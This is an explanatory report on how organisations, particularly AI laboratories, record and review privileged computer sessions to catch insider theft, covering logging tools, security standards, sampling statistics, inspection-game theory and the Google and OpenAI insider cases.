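# Reviewing recorded privileged sessions: who watches, how alert fatigue affects them, and what it costs

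## What does it mean to review a recorded privileged session?

Privileged access lets a person or program do far more on a computer system than an ordinary user can, such as read every file, copy a database, change other people's permissions or switch off a safeguard. System administrators and some engineers and researchers need it to do their jobs. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists data theft, espionage, sabotage and the bypassing of safety controls among the harms that misuse of such access can cause. A privileged session is a period in which a person or program uses access that could expose, change or copy sensitive systems or data. Organisations often keep a session recording, which may be text (the commands and their output), screen video or both.

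To review a recorded privileged session, a person must examine the recording and reach a verdict on it. Using software to store, index or score the recording may be useful, but does not count as review.

At an AI laboratory, the people with this kind of access include researchers, because they work with the models every day. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case, an alleged attempt at secret recording, as a reason for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access.

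Suppose a researcher opens a checkpoint of an unreleased model in a notebook. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run the model. A notebook is a document in which she writes short blocks of code, called cells, and runs them one at a time. Her first cell loads the checkpoint, the next few measure how some layers of the network respond to test prompts, and the last writes a modified copy to another storage location. This is ordinary research, but a thief's session could contain the same cells in the same order, with a different destination in the last cell.

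### Text logs and screen video

How much a reviewer can learn from that session, and how fast, depends on what the recording holds. Databricks, whose data platform includes notebooks, offers a log of each notebook cell's text, running time and status. According to Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs*, the result field stays empty, and the log is off until an administrator turns it on. So a reviewer could read that the researcher loaded the weights and saved a copy, but not what the notebook displayed. A terminal recording holds more. The tool described in Red Hat's *Recording sessions* records both the user's input and the terminal's output as text, and can play them back.

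Video takes much more storage than text. *Session Recording and Playback*, from Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, puts one full redraw of a high-definition screen at about 250 kilobytes, enough space for some forty thousand words of plain text. *Session monitoring*, from another vendor, Bravura Security, estimates that recording 100 IT staff for eight hours a day takes about 24 terabytes a year.

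Text logs and video recordings differ more in how long they take to review than in how much disk space they use. Software can search text, and a person can skim it. Engineers at Databricks ran a static analysis tool (a program that inspects code without executing it) over notebook logs to find mishandled passwords and keys, but warned that such scans do not replace access controls. An hour of bare video takes an hour to watch at normal speed. To shorten the review, vendors also capture keystrokes, clipboard contents and window titles, so that a reviewer can jump to a time-stamped event.

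Bravura Security recommends considering video capture of the whole desktop because it shows what the user did with a sensitive file after opening it. Viewing the file briefly and then deleting it is normal troubleshooting, but sending a copy to a personal email account is not. Neither format records the reason for an action. Whether the researcher's last cell was legitimate depends on whether her project had approval to write there, which a reviewer has to find out elsewhere.

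### From capture to verdict

Her recording has a long way to go before anyone reaches a verdict on it.

A session must be recorded before anyone can review it, and Teleport offers two ways to do this. In synchronous mode, the software sends each event to a central server as it happens and ends the session if it cannot record. In asynchronous mode, it writes to the local disk and uploads the recording afterwards. People can then keep working through a network fault, but the only copy stays on one machine until the upload. If that machine fails mid-session, the partial recording stays on its disk and may not be uploaded until about 35 minutes after the service is back.

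The recording must then be stored. In Okta's *Session recording*, a gateway holds a temporary file, and the customer's team keeps the finished log there or moves it to cloud storage. Okta signs the logs so that attackers cannot alter them to hide their actions. The document covers storage, signing and encryption but doesn't mention anyone reviewing the recordings. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* warns that version 8 of its operating system stores recordings in memory by default, so a reboot erases them. Teleport's web page lists a session for viewing only if both the recording store and a separate audit log are working.

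Scoring is the step where software estimates how much attention a session deserves. In Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries*, a language model writes a short account of the session and assigns it a risk level. The feature is off by default and handles only sessions that match a policy the customer has written. By default, it sends the model only sessions of up to 200 kilobytes. A training script that prints a hundred-character line every second exceeds that limit in about half an hour. Users cannot request a summary manually later, so a session that isn't summarized automatically stays without a score. Each server processes at most 150 summaries at a time, and further sessions wait.

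The session then has to enter a queue based on its score. Teleport issues the risk level as an event, which the customer can forward to the software where its security team collects logs. Someone has to write the rule that determines whether the event becomes an alert, an automatic notice that a session may need a person's attention. The queue often belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Its members triage the queue, deciding which alerts or sessions to examine more closely and in what order. A session with a low score usually goes no further, so nobody sees its recording, summary or risk level.

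Vendors admit fairly openly that organisations do not fully analyse everything they record. Arent and Boreddy say so in *Automate compliance session review with Teleport and Amazon Bedrock*, a joint article by employees of Teleport and Amazon's cloud business, and mention teams that employ several people full-time to watch playback. They give no figures for either, though actual review does seem to be scarce. Their risk levels are meant to prioritise human review, yet they also advertise that teams can build alerts "without ever manually reviewing a recording". That may be a sensible use of staff, but it means that only the software checks the sessions it rates as harmless.

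If the researcher's session comes up for review, the reviewer needs permission to open the recording, because recordings are themselves sensitive. Bravura Security has one person request a recording and another authorise the request, and advises approving about 80% of requests automatically so that approvers do not tire. The reviewer then reads or watches the recording, looks up the researcher's project, and perhaps asks her manager about the storage location.

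The verdict may be that the session was harmless, a careless breach of policy, suspected misuse, or "cannot tell". If an alert led to the review of a harmless session, the alert may have been a benign trigger, which means it correctly matched its rule but has a legitimate explanation. For example, the rule may flag weights copied to a new location, and the user copied them with approval. The form needs a "cannot tell" option, because a reviewer in a hurry will otherwise record those sessions as harmless.

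The final step is escalation, in which the reviewer passes a suspicious case to people who can suspend access, preserve evidence and question the person concerned. The review protects very little if none of them reads the case.

### Five kinds of review

What prompts a person to look at a session varies, and the choice settles most of what review can achieve.

In live watching, someone follows the session as it happens. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that many security programmes draw on, includes this as an optional extension of its control on session auditing. Bravura Security lets a watcher with the right permission cut the session off. A live watcher can therefore stop a copy before it is complete, but has to pay attention for as long as the session lasts.

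Complete review afterwards means that a person examines every recording within a defined scope from beginning to end. The review can wait for office hours, and a text record makes it quicker, but any theft will already have happened by the time the reviewer sees it. It is practical for a handful of sessions a week on the most sensitive system.

With random sampling, reviewers watch only a minority of sessions, but every session has a known probability of selection, however low the software rated its risk. The sample can therefore reveal kinds of misuse that no rule was written to detect.

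In alert-led review, people examine only the sessions that a rule or score has flagged. This concentrates their effort, but the quality of the review depends on how well the rule or score selects sessions.

Consultation after an incident is different again, because something outside the recordings raises a suspicion and investigators then go back to them to see what happened. NIST's session-auditing control fits this use well. It calls for the capability to record, view, hear or log a user's session in circumstances the organisation defines, and its example is suspicion of a specific individual. An organisation can satisfy the control without anyone routinely looking at recordings.

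A criminal case involving Google shows how much alert-led review can differ from consulting records after an incident. The evidence consisted of activity logs and door cameras, not session recordings, so the case is only an analogy. According to the US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google logged employees' file transfers, and automated tools and human analysts regularly assessed its access data for malicious activity. Ding, a software engineer, nevertheless uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 500 according to that indictment and more than 1,000 according to the department's later charges.

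On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed within six days. When an investigator asked about those files, he said he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The indictment mentions no search of his older activity until around 29 December, after Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Google then found the earlier uploads in logs it already had, nineteen months after the first upload. Investigators also reviewed existing footage from the cameras at his building's entrance and saw a colleague scanning his badge for him while he was in China.

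(Ding's trial ended in January 2026 with guilty verdicts on fourteen counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) relates how a judge later threw out the seven for economic espionage and let the seven for theft of trade secrets stand. He is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes.)

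### The example lab, and five numbers

A hypothetical lab, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple, can be used to compare ways of choosing sessions to review. It has 300 researchers, each with ten one-hour privileged sessions a week, which makes 3,000 sessions a week and 150,000 in a 50-week year. By Bravura Security's formula, a year of the lab's screen video would take about 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Playing it back at normal speed would take 150,000 hours.

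Now suppose that 15 of those sessions contain real misuse, and that the lab's software flags some sessions for a person to examine. The 15 is invented too, and so are the results:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 12 | 1,500 | 1,512 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 148,485 | 148,488 |
| Total | 15 | 149,985 | 150,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain misuse, 15 in 150,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity is the share of sessions containing misuse that the software flags, 12 out of 15, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain misuse, 12 out of 1,512, or about 0.8%.

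The false positive rate is the share of *harmless sessions* that the software flags, which here is 1,500 out of 149,985, or 1%. The false alert share is the share of *alerts* that turn out to be harmless, which is 1,500 out of 1,512, or just over 99%. The second figure is about a hundred times the first because it divides the same 1,500 sessions by a much smaller total. A vendor who promises 1% false positives and an analyst who complains that 99% of the alerts are false may therefore be describing the same product.

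People often confuse these two, and some papers add to the confusion by calling the false alert share the "false alarm rate". The same mix-up happens in weather forecasting. *Corrigendum* (2009), in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, corrects "false alarm rate" in an earlier paper by the same meteorologists to "false alarm ratio", their field's term for the false alert share. Asking "out of what?" whenever a percentage of false alarms appears helps avoid the mistake.

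Real tornado forecasts from 1884, analysed in *Finley Tornados* by the Australian weather research group CAWCR, show the same gap. The forecaster, Finley, predicted a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, a false alert share of 72%. But there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so his false positive rate was only 2.6%. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were right, but a critic pointed out that he could have reached 98.2% by never predicting a tornado. Overall accuracy is even less useful in the example lab, where software that flagged nothing would catch no one but still classify about 99.99% of sessions correctly.

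Sensitivity also applies to people. If the lab's reviewers recognise three quarters of the misuse that reaches them, they identify 9 of the 12 flagged cases, and the combined sensitivity of the software and the reviewers is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

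## Who watches the recordings, and how often?

The example lab's reviewers can reach that 60% only if they open all 1,512 flagged sessions, about thirty a week. Standards from NIST, the payment card industry and the North American power grid require people to keep and check logs, which is much less work than examining recordings. They would not require the reviewers to open any of the flagged sessions.

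### What the standards require

Control AU-6 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to review and analyse its audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, and to report what it finds. Each organisation decides how often to do this and what counts as inappropriate or unusual.

FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces NIST's wording in its *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. As of May 2026, that document does not fill in the review frequency that NIST leaves blank in AU-6, and refers to the programme's separate rules on vulnerability detection.

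AU-6 also leaves open who reviews the records. The organisation must name the people who receive the findings, but not the reviewers. The control itself does not stop an administrator from reviewing the records of his own work, although NIST covers separation of duties elsewhere in the catalogue.

An audit record also holds much less than a session recording. It must show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its cause, its outcome and who was involved. For the researcher who saved a modified checkpoint to another storage location, the audit record might show that her account wrote a file there at 3.40 pm and that the write succeeded. It need not include the code in her notebook, so an organisation can comply with AU-6 for years without anyone opening a recording.

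Recordings come under AU-14, NIST's session-auditing control, which requires organisations to be able to record sessions but not to watch the recordings routinely. According to NIST's explanation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit*, session auditing can include tracking keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers, in addition to ordinary event logging. An organisation that uses AU-14 must also consult its lawyers.

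FedRAMP has three baselines of NIST controls, called Class B, Class C and Class D, from smallest to largest. All three include AU-6, but none includes AU-14, so a cloud provider can meet even the largest baseline without being able to record a session.

One optional extension of AU-6 comes closer to session review. It requires a full text analysis of logged privileged commands on a separate system, presumably so that an administrator who controls the original machine cannot tamper with the analysis. However, software can do this analysis, and FedRAMP leaves this extension out of its baselines too.

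The payment card industry has the tightest schedule. Under requirement 10.4 of PCI DSS, the industry's security standard, businesses that handle card data must review their most important logs every day, using automated mechanisms. A business can comply by having software read every line and a person follow up on the exceptions. That may be the only practical way to get through a day's logs, but it means a company can truthfully report daily review when no person has looked at most of the activity.

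The power grid's rule is less frequent but in one respect better aimed. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, a standard from the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, has a requirement numbered R4.4 on this. At least every 15 days, utilities must review a summary or a sample of the security events logged on their high-impact systems, those whose failure would do the grid most harm. The purpose is to find incidents that nobody has detected. A separate requirement covers alerts, so the R4.4 review gives people a reason to look at activity that set off no alarm. (The earlier version, as quoted in myctrl.tools' *CIP-007-6 4.4*, has the same 15-day limit but refers to "logged events" rather than "logged security events".)

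R4.4 has two large gaps as a model for session review. The first is that utilities have to log only successful logins, failed attempts to log in or gain access, and malicious code. A log with only those entries would show that the researcher logged in, but nothing she did afterwards.

NERC also leaves the amount of reviewing open. Each utility determines the summary or sample, and there is no minimum size. As evidence, NERC suggests a description of the review, any findings, and dated proof that it took place. The example lab runs about 6,400 sessions in each 15-day period. If it came under this rule, it could comply by having someone read a page of login totals. Having someone watch thirty complete recordings each period would go well beyond the rule, but it would take thirty hours at normal speed and cover less than 0.5% of the sessions. Whether such a small sample would catch any misuse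 depends on how common misuse is.

### How many organisations look?

The best-known figure comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2016), which reported that less than 5% of organisations tracked and reviewed privileged activity in 2015. Its research director Felix Gaehtgens said the rest, at best, controlled access and logged who used it, when and where, but not what they did.

That is an expert's estimate, and it can't be checked because the press release it appeared in gave no sample size or survey method. The release also promoted two Gartner conferences on access management. It included a forecast that 25% of organisations would review privileged activity by 2018 and cut data leaks by a third, but this doesn't show how many organisations actually did so.

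Public auditors offer firmer evidence because they examine what agencies do. The Auditor-General of New South Wales, Australia, found in 2017 that 61% of agencies did not regularly monitor privileged users. In 2019, 35% did not review those users' activity. In 2024, 9 of 26 agencies (35%) failed to restrict or monitor privileged access effectively.

The auditors counted different things each time, so those figures do not establish that a big improvement was followed by a plateau. The 2024 count combines two faults, so an agency that read its logs carefully but gave administrator rights to too many people could still be among the nine. An agency that read its logs once a year might pass a test for "activity reviews" and fail one for "regular monitoring".

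The 2017 figure is more useful as an upper limit. If 61% of agencies did not regularly monitor privileged users by any method, at most 39% regularly watched recordings. The true share was probably far lower, since reading a log report would also count as monitoring. That broad definition may also explain most of the gap between 39% and Gartner's 5%, though the two figures also cover different kinds of organisation.

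Both sets of numbers concern privileged activity in general, and neither shows how many organisations have people watching recordings.

Police forces also store far more body-camera video than anyone could watch. Supervisors and lawyers generally watch it after a complaint, a use of force or an arrest that is heading to court. Some forces also have supervisors spot-check footage from ordinary shifts.

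The comparison probably makes session review look better than it is. Someone an officer has mistreated may complain, and a defendant's lawyer has good reason to ask for the video. But someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so the laboratory may not notice the theft. If it opens recordings only after a complaint, it may not review the relevant one for a long time.

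### The recorder at OpenAI

The fullest public account of an AI laboratory consulting its records about an employee comes from a criminal case. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has tried him, so the details are allegations. The case is only an analogy because it concerns a hidden microphone rather than a privileged session.

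The complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), puts the discovery at about 30 September. Staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days before. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, went through the court documents and described several kinds of record:

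| Record | Date | What it allegedly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to OpenAI's internal AI agent | About mid-August | Alfozan asking which rooms held six or more people, and where outside partners usually met |
| Office security cameras | Ten days in September | Alfozan near the conference room |
| Requests to a chatbot, from an account linked to his wife, who is not charged | 24 to 30 September | Step-by-step work on building a recorder |
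| A camera placed in the room after the discovery | 5 October | Alfozan checking behind the television |

The August requests and most of the September footage already existed when staff found the device, but it is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI had looked at either before then. Fortune, which published Gioino's article, asked the company whether it had known before the discovery about the requests to its internal agent, and had received no answer by publication.

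An earlier look at these requests might have achieved less than expected. Many employees need a room for six or walk past a conference room, so some of the requests would have seemed ordinary. Others were stranger. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), Alfozan also used the internal tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A reviewer who drew one request at random probably would not have asked him why he wanted to know, though one who read them all together might have.

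The footage was even harder to use in advance. Before 30 September, a person watching it would have had no particular room in mind. It became informative once investigators had a room and a date from the recorder, and someone could search for people who had been near that room without a reason.

Two extensions of AU-6 in NIST's catalogue do provide for combining such information. One has organisations compare audit records with information from monitoring physical access, and the other with information from nontechnical sources. FedRAMP includes the first only in Class D and doesn't include the second in any baseline.

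Whether the case also involved copying files is in dispute. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Someone presumably searched the records of his access before OpenAI said this, but that search would have been a response to the incident rather than routine review.

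In November prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The two statements can both be true, because a company has confidential files other than weights, code and customer data. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that his lawyer was wrongly assuming the investigation was over.

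(A magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relates. The government has since asked a judge to order him back into custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.)

Of the two alleged methods, a reviewer could more easily spot the upload to Dropbox, because the recording would show a command, a web address or a window. If someone photographed the monitor with a phone, the recording would show only an open file, just as it would if an employee were reading the file for work.

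At Google, by contrast, the company's logs recorded Linwei Ding's uploads, but investigators did not find the first of them until nineteen months later. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first alleged requests and the discovery of the device. These delays may not be typical, because cases reach court only when somebody has noticed something and prosecutors think it serious enough to charge. If reviewers catch an employee early and the company quietly dismisses him, outsiders may never hear of it.

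### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has said little about routine review since the arrest. In an article carried by AsiaOne, its spokesperson responded to complaints from former and current employees by saying that the company invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions showed the security programme working. Neither that reply nor the earlier statement about model weights covers how many staff sessions are reviewed, who reviews them or how reviewers choose them. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep such numbers private, since an employee who knew that reviewers opened, say, one session in two hundred could plan around that rate.

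The employees complained mostly about access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the reporters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They added that its size may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now search it. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

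Wide access of that sort makes theft easier and recordings harder to review. If a researcher may open only her own project's files, a reviewer who sees her reading another team's code can identify a breach within minutes. If everyone may open nearly everything, reading that code is permitted, and the reviewer has to find out why she did it. With thirty flagged sessions a week, the lab's reviewers would spend much of their time asking colleagues why they had opened particular files.

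Tighter permissions would save some of that work, but they slow research, and competition makes laboratories reluctant to accept delay. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The company seems to have given security more priority since then. One of the reporters' sources said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. It is not publicly known whether any of them review sessions.

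## How much misuse can a random sample catch?

The power grid's 15-day rule lets each utility choose its sample size. How much misuse a sample catches depends on that size and on how many sessions involve misuse.

Suppose the example lab reviews a randomly chosen fraction *f* = 2% of its sessions, or 60 of the 3,000 each week. Its reviewers recognise the misuse in *s* = 80% of the bad sessions they open, a sensitivity slightly better than the three quarters assumed earlier.

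To catch a theft that takes one session, the lab has to pick that session and the reviewer has to recognise what it shows. The chance of both is *fs*, or 0.02 × 0.8, which is 1.6%. The session therefore gets through with probability 1 − *fs*, or 98.4%. Someone who misuses access in *k* sessions escapes only if all of them get through, so the chance of catching him at least once is

1 − (1 − *fs*)ᵏ

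| Sessions with misuse | Chance of a catch at 2% | Share to review for a 50% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.6% | 62.5% (1,875 a week) |
| 10 | 15% | 8.4% (251 a week) |
| 50 | 55% | 1.7% (52 a week) |

Random sampling can catch repeated misuse, but it will nearly always miss a single theft. To have an even chance of catching misuse that occurs in only one session, reviewers would have to watch more than three fifths of the researchers' sessions. If they recognised less than half of the misuse they saw, even watching every recording would not give them an even chance.

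The example lab has 15 sessions a year that involve misuse. If 15 different people are responsible for one each, the lab will catch one of them about every four years by reviewing a 2% sample. If one person is responsible for all 15, the lab has about a 21% chance of catching that person within the year.

Sampling also tends to find a habit late. On average the first catch comes at about the 63rd bad session, so someone who misuses access once a week would last more than a year. That may still be worthwhile against a person who reads other teams' code every few days. It is much less use against someone who needs one session to copy a model's weights. (Random review may also discourage some people from trying, which is a separate benefit.)

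Linwei Ding stole from Google repeatedly. Trial evidence showed that he took more than two thousand pages over about a year, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge who later acquitted him of espionage called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google had only activity logs, but if he had uploaded the pages in fifty recorded sessions, a 2% sample would have had roughly a 55% chance of catching him.

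### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula holds only if sessions are selected independently of what people do. Drawing exactly 60 sessions a week, instead of giving each session its own 2% chance, makes almost no difference. But if a busy reviewer always opens the sessions that came in on Monday morning, anyone who notices can copy data on Thursday without being reviewed.

The formula also treats each recognition as independent, which is less plausible. It gives reviewers an 80% chance of recognising each bad session they watch, whatever happened in earlier ones, but a thief probably repeats a method that works, and a reviewer who misreads it once may well misread it again. In the extreme case, reviewers always recognise the methods of 80% of thieves and never recognise those of the other 20%. The chance of a catch is then *s* × (1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ). For fifty sessions that is 51% instead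 of 55%, a small difference, but for two hundred it is 79% instead of 96%. More sampling cannot raise it above 80%.

A thief might also split one large copy into fifty small ones that look more like ordinary work. If this cut the reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 20%, the lab's chance of catching him would be 18%, rather than the 55% in the table. That is still far above the 1.6% for a single session, so he would do better to take everything at once if the lab relied on sampling alone.

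### Dividing a fixed number of hours

In stratified sampling, the lab sorts sessions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. *Effective Interactive Privileged Access Review* (Ramaseshan, 2018) similarly recommends reviewing logs more often for access that is used more and for systems that matter more. It also recommends that reviewers focus on commands that copy, change or delete data, and check each one against the ticket that justified the access.

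That suits IT support, where most work begins with a ticket. A researcher's notebook may contain dozens of copies that nobody approved individually, so an AI laboratory would probably have to sort by person and by model instead.

Suppose the example lab has 60 review hours a week, enough for 60 sessions. It could divide those hours as follows, putting any session that fits several groups into the one with the highest rate. The group sizes are invented.

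| Group | Sessions a week | Hours | Rate | Chance of catching one bad session | Chance if there are ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Departing staff | 30 | 12 | 40% | 32% | 98% |
| New access | 120 | 12 | 10% | 8% | 57% |
| Most sensitive models | 300 | 18 | 6% | 4.8% | 39% |
| Everything else | 2,550 | 18 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The first three rows look much better than a flat 2%, but the total amount of reviewing is the same. If a single theft is equally likely to be in any of the 3,000 sessions, this split catches it 1.6% of the time, as the flat rate does. The split helps only if the lab guesses correctly where thefts happen. If 20% of thefts involve departing staff, 20% new access and 30% the most sensitive models, the overall chance of catching one rises to nearly 10%. If they all fall under "everything else", the chance drops to about a third of what the flat rate gives.

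It is reasonable to sample departing staff at a higher rate, but a lab should also sample their recordings from the weeks before they gave notice. The trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so a higher rate that began with his resignation would not have covered that session. The lab can sample those earlier weeks only if it has kept the recordings.

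In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press showed why it is a mistake to set review rates in proportion to suspicion, so that a person who seems a hundred times riskier gets a hundred times the scrutiny, when a search repeatedly draws people at random. He was writing about airport screening, but his mathematics also applies to a search for one researcher who repeatedly misuses privileged access.

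Say that one of the lab's 300 researchers misuses her access in one of her ten sessions each week. The lab considers ten of its researchers a hundred times as likely as each of the other 290 to be the culprit, and its guess is sound. With 60 reviews a week, the average waits before a catch are:

| Rule for setting rates | Reviews of the ten | Reviews of the 290 | Wait if she is one of the ten | Wait if she is not | Overall wait |
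|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same for everyone | 2 | 58 | 63 weeks | 63 weeks | 63 weeks |
| In proportion to suspicion | 47 | 13 | 3 weeks | 269 weeks | 63 weeks |
| Square root of suspicion | 15 | 45 | 8 weeks | 81 weeks | 25 weeks |

Reviewing people in proportion to how suspicious they are does no better on average than ignoring suspicion. Reviewers spend most of their time rechecking the same ten people, and if the culprit is someone else, they take about five years to reach her. Press found that the average wait is shortest when reviewers check people in proportion to the square root of suspicion, so someone a hundred times as suspicious is checked ten times as often.

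Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, treat the same problem but allow for searchers who sometimes fail to recognise the target. The rate should then follow the square root of the suspicion divided by the sensitivity, so the lab should look more often where misuse is harder to spot. They also exclude nobody who could be the culprit, because the search would never end if it skipped that person.

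That last argument assumes an open-ended search. Hoogstrate and Klaassen acknowledge that other researchers disagree with it when the number of checks is limited, and say the aim should then be to minimise the chance of missing the culprit. If there is a single theft and the thief never reacts to the review rates, a lab with that aim should review every session in the riskiest group before starting on the next riskiest, which would leave most groups with no review at all.

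The statistics alone do not show that every group needs a sampling rate above zero. One practical reason to sample every group anyway is that a lab that never samples a group has no way of learning that it misjudged that group. A stronger reason is that thieves do react to sampling rates, and a group that is never sampled becomes a safe place to steal from once somebody works out that it exists.

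### A thief who knows the rates

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else chooses, is the natural tool for that problem. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. In an example from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. If obeying the rule is worth 0 either way, breaking it has a higher average payoff unless the inspector checks at least two thirds of the time.

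Constant inspection is not stable in this game because nobody violates and the effort seems wasted, but everybody violates if the inspector never looks. Both players end up choosing at random, and some violations continue.

An inspector with a limited number of visits must also decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on a game by Melvin Dresher in which the violator can see each inspection as it happens, so he can violate without being caught once no visits remain. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over three weeks, and the violator loses as much if he is caught as he gains if he escapes. The inspector should use her visit in the first week with probability one quarter. If she still has it in the second week, she should use it then with probability one third, and otherwise save it for the last week.

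Von Stengel extends this to repeated violations with different rewards, such as a series of nuclear material thefts where the reward is greatest once the thief has enough for a bomb. Under his assumptions, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many earlier thefts succeeded, which the inspector wouldn't know. But he also assumes that an inspector who looks during a violation always catches it, which is far too optimistic for a reviewer reading notebook cells.

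An AI laboratory has an advantage over Dresher's inspector. A researcher normally can't see which recordings a reviewer has opened, and the lab can draw its sample after the week ends. The researcher therefore can't see the review hours run out during the week.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) examines what to inspect rather than when to inspect it. Its running example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The auditor announces the probability of checking each target and a level of punishment, and the employee then attacks whichever target suits him best. Punishment also harms the auditor, because heavy penalties create a fearful workplace.

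The main result is an efficient method for computing a policy as close to the best one as the auditor likes. Under this policy, the auditor raises the inspection rates on attractive targets until the attacker expects the same payoff from each. The auditor leaves a target unchecked only if the attacker would still not prefer it.

Applying this to the example lab changes how it should divide the 60 hours. Suppose 100 sessions a week use the most valuable model, where a successful theft is worth 10 units to the thief, and a theft in any of the other 2,900 sessions is worth 4. A thief who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of 10. If the lab reviews 2% of the sessions in each group, he targets the most valuable model and expects to gain about 9.7 units. The lab does best by spending 38 hours on that model's sessions and 22 on the rest, for review rates of 38% and about 0.8%. He then expects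 to gain about 3.9 units from either group.

This is a large improvement, but theft is still profitable. To make it unprofitable everywhere, the lab would have to review about 1,100 sessions a week. If the penalty were 1,000 units instead of 10, 16 reviews a week would be enough. The number of reviews needed therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which the lab doesn't know and mostly doesn't control. A researcher with a career and family nearby may fear prosecution a great deal, but someone who will be in another country before anyone opens the recording has much less to fear.

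The calculation also assumes that a caught thief loses what he took. A hospital or tax office can often recover money, but a lab that reviews sessions afterwards can't take back a stolen copy of its weights. If a caught thief keeps his 10 units and loses only the penalty of 10, he has an expected profit of 2 even when the lab reviews every session on the valuable model at 80% sensitivity.

In Blocki and colleagues' model, the auditor can check only one target. The later *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several auditors, each able to check only certain targets. This is closer to a laboratory, where a reviewer may lack the clearance or expertise to judge another team's work.

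*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who misreport their circumstances to obtain benefits or credit, and assumes that they settle on the pattern of cheating that hurts the auditor most. Again, the best audit rates make the tempting lies equally worthwhile. Under these assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the week's claims, which would be convenient for a lab that wants a fixed policy. But the paper also assumes that the auditor knows what each false claim is worth to the person making it and can impose a penalty at least as large.

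### What happened with hospital records

Most of these results are theorems, but Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) tested a policy on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in *Get Your Workload in Order*. Staff there opened electronic records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the center's privacy officers could investigate.

In their model, the auditor puts alert types in a random order and limits the effort spent on each. Would-be snoops know how likely each order is, but not which one the auditor will use. Even a restricted version of the auditor's problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the researchers used approximations.

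The test used seven types of alert, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname and address, which together averaged about 420 alerts. When auditors could investigate 90 of them, less than a quarter, the policy left none of the simulated snoops with a reason to snoop. Investigating the most harmful types first, always in the same order, did very badly because a snoop could choose a type that the auditors never reached.

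The study combined real alert counts with hypothetical snoops. The researchers chose the payoffs, with gains of 10 to 27 and a penalty of 15, and admitted that they did not know how sensitive the result was to those values. They also assumed that snoops are fully rational and act only once, and that the auditor knows who the possible offenders are. An AI laboratory cannot count on any of this, and its reviewers may never get an alert if the theft looks like ordinary research.

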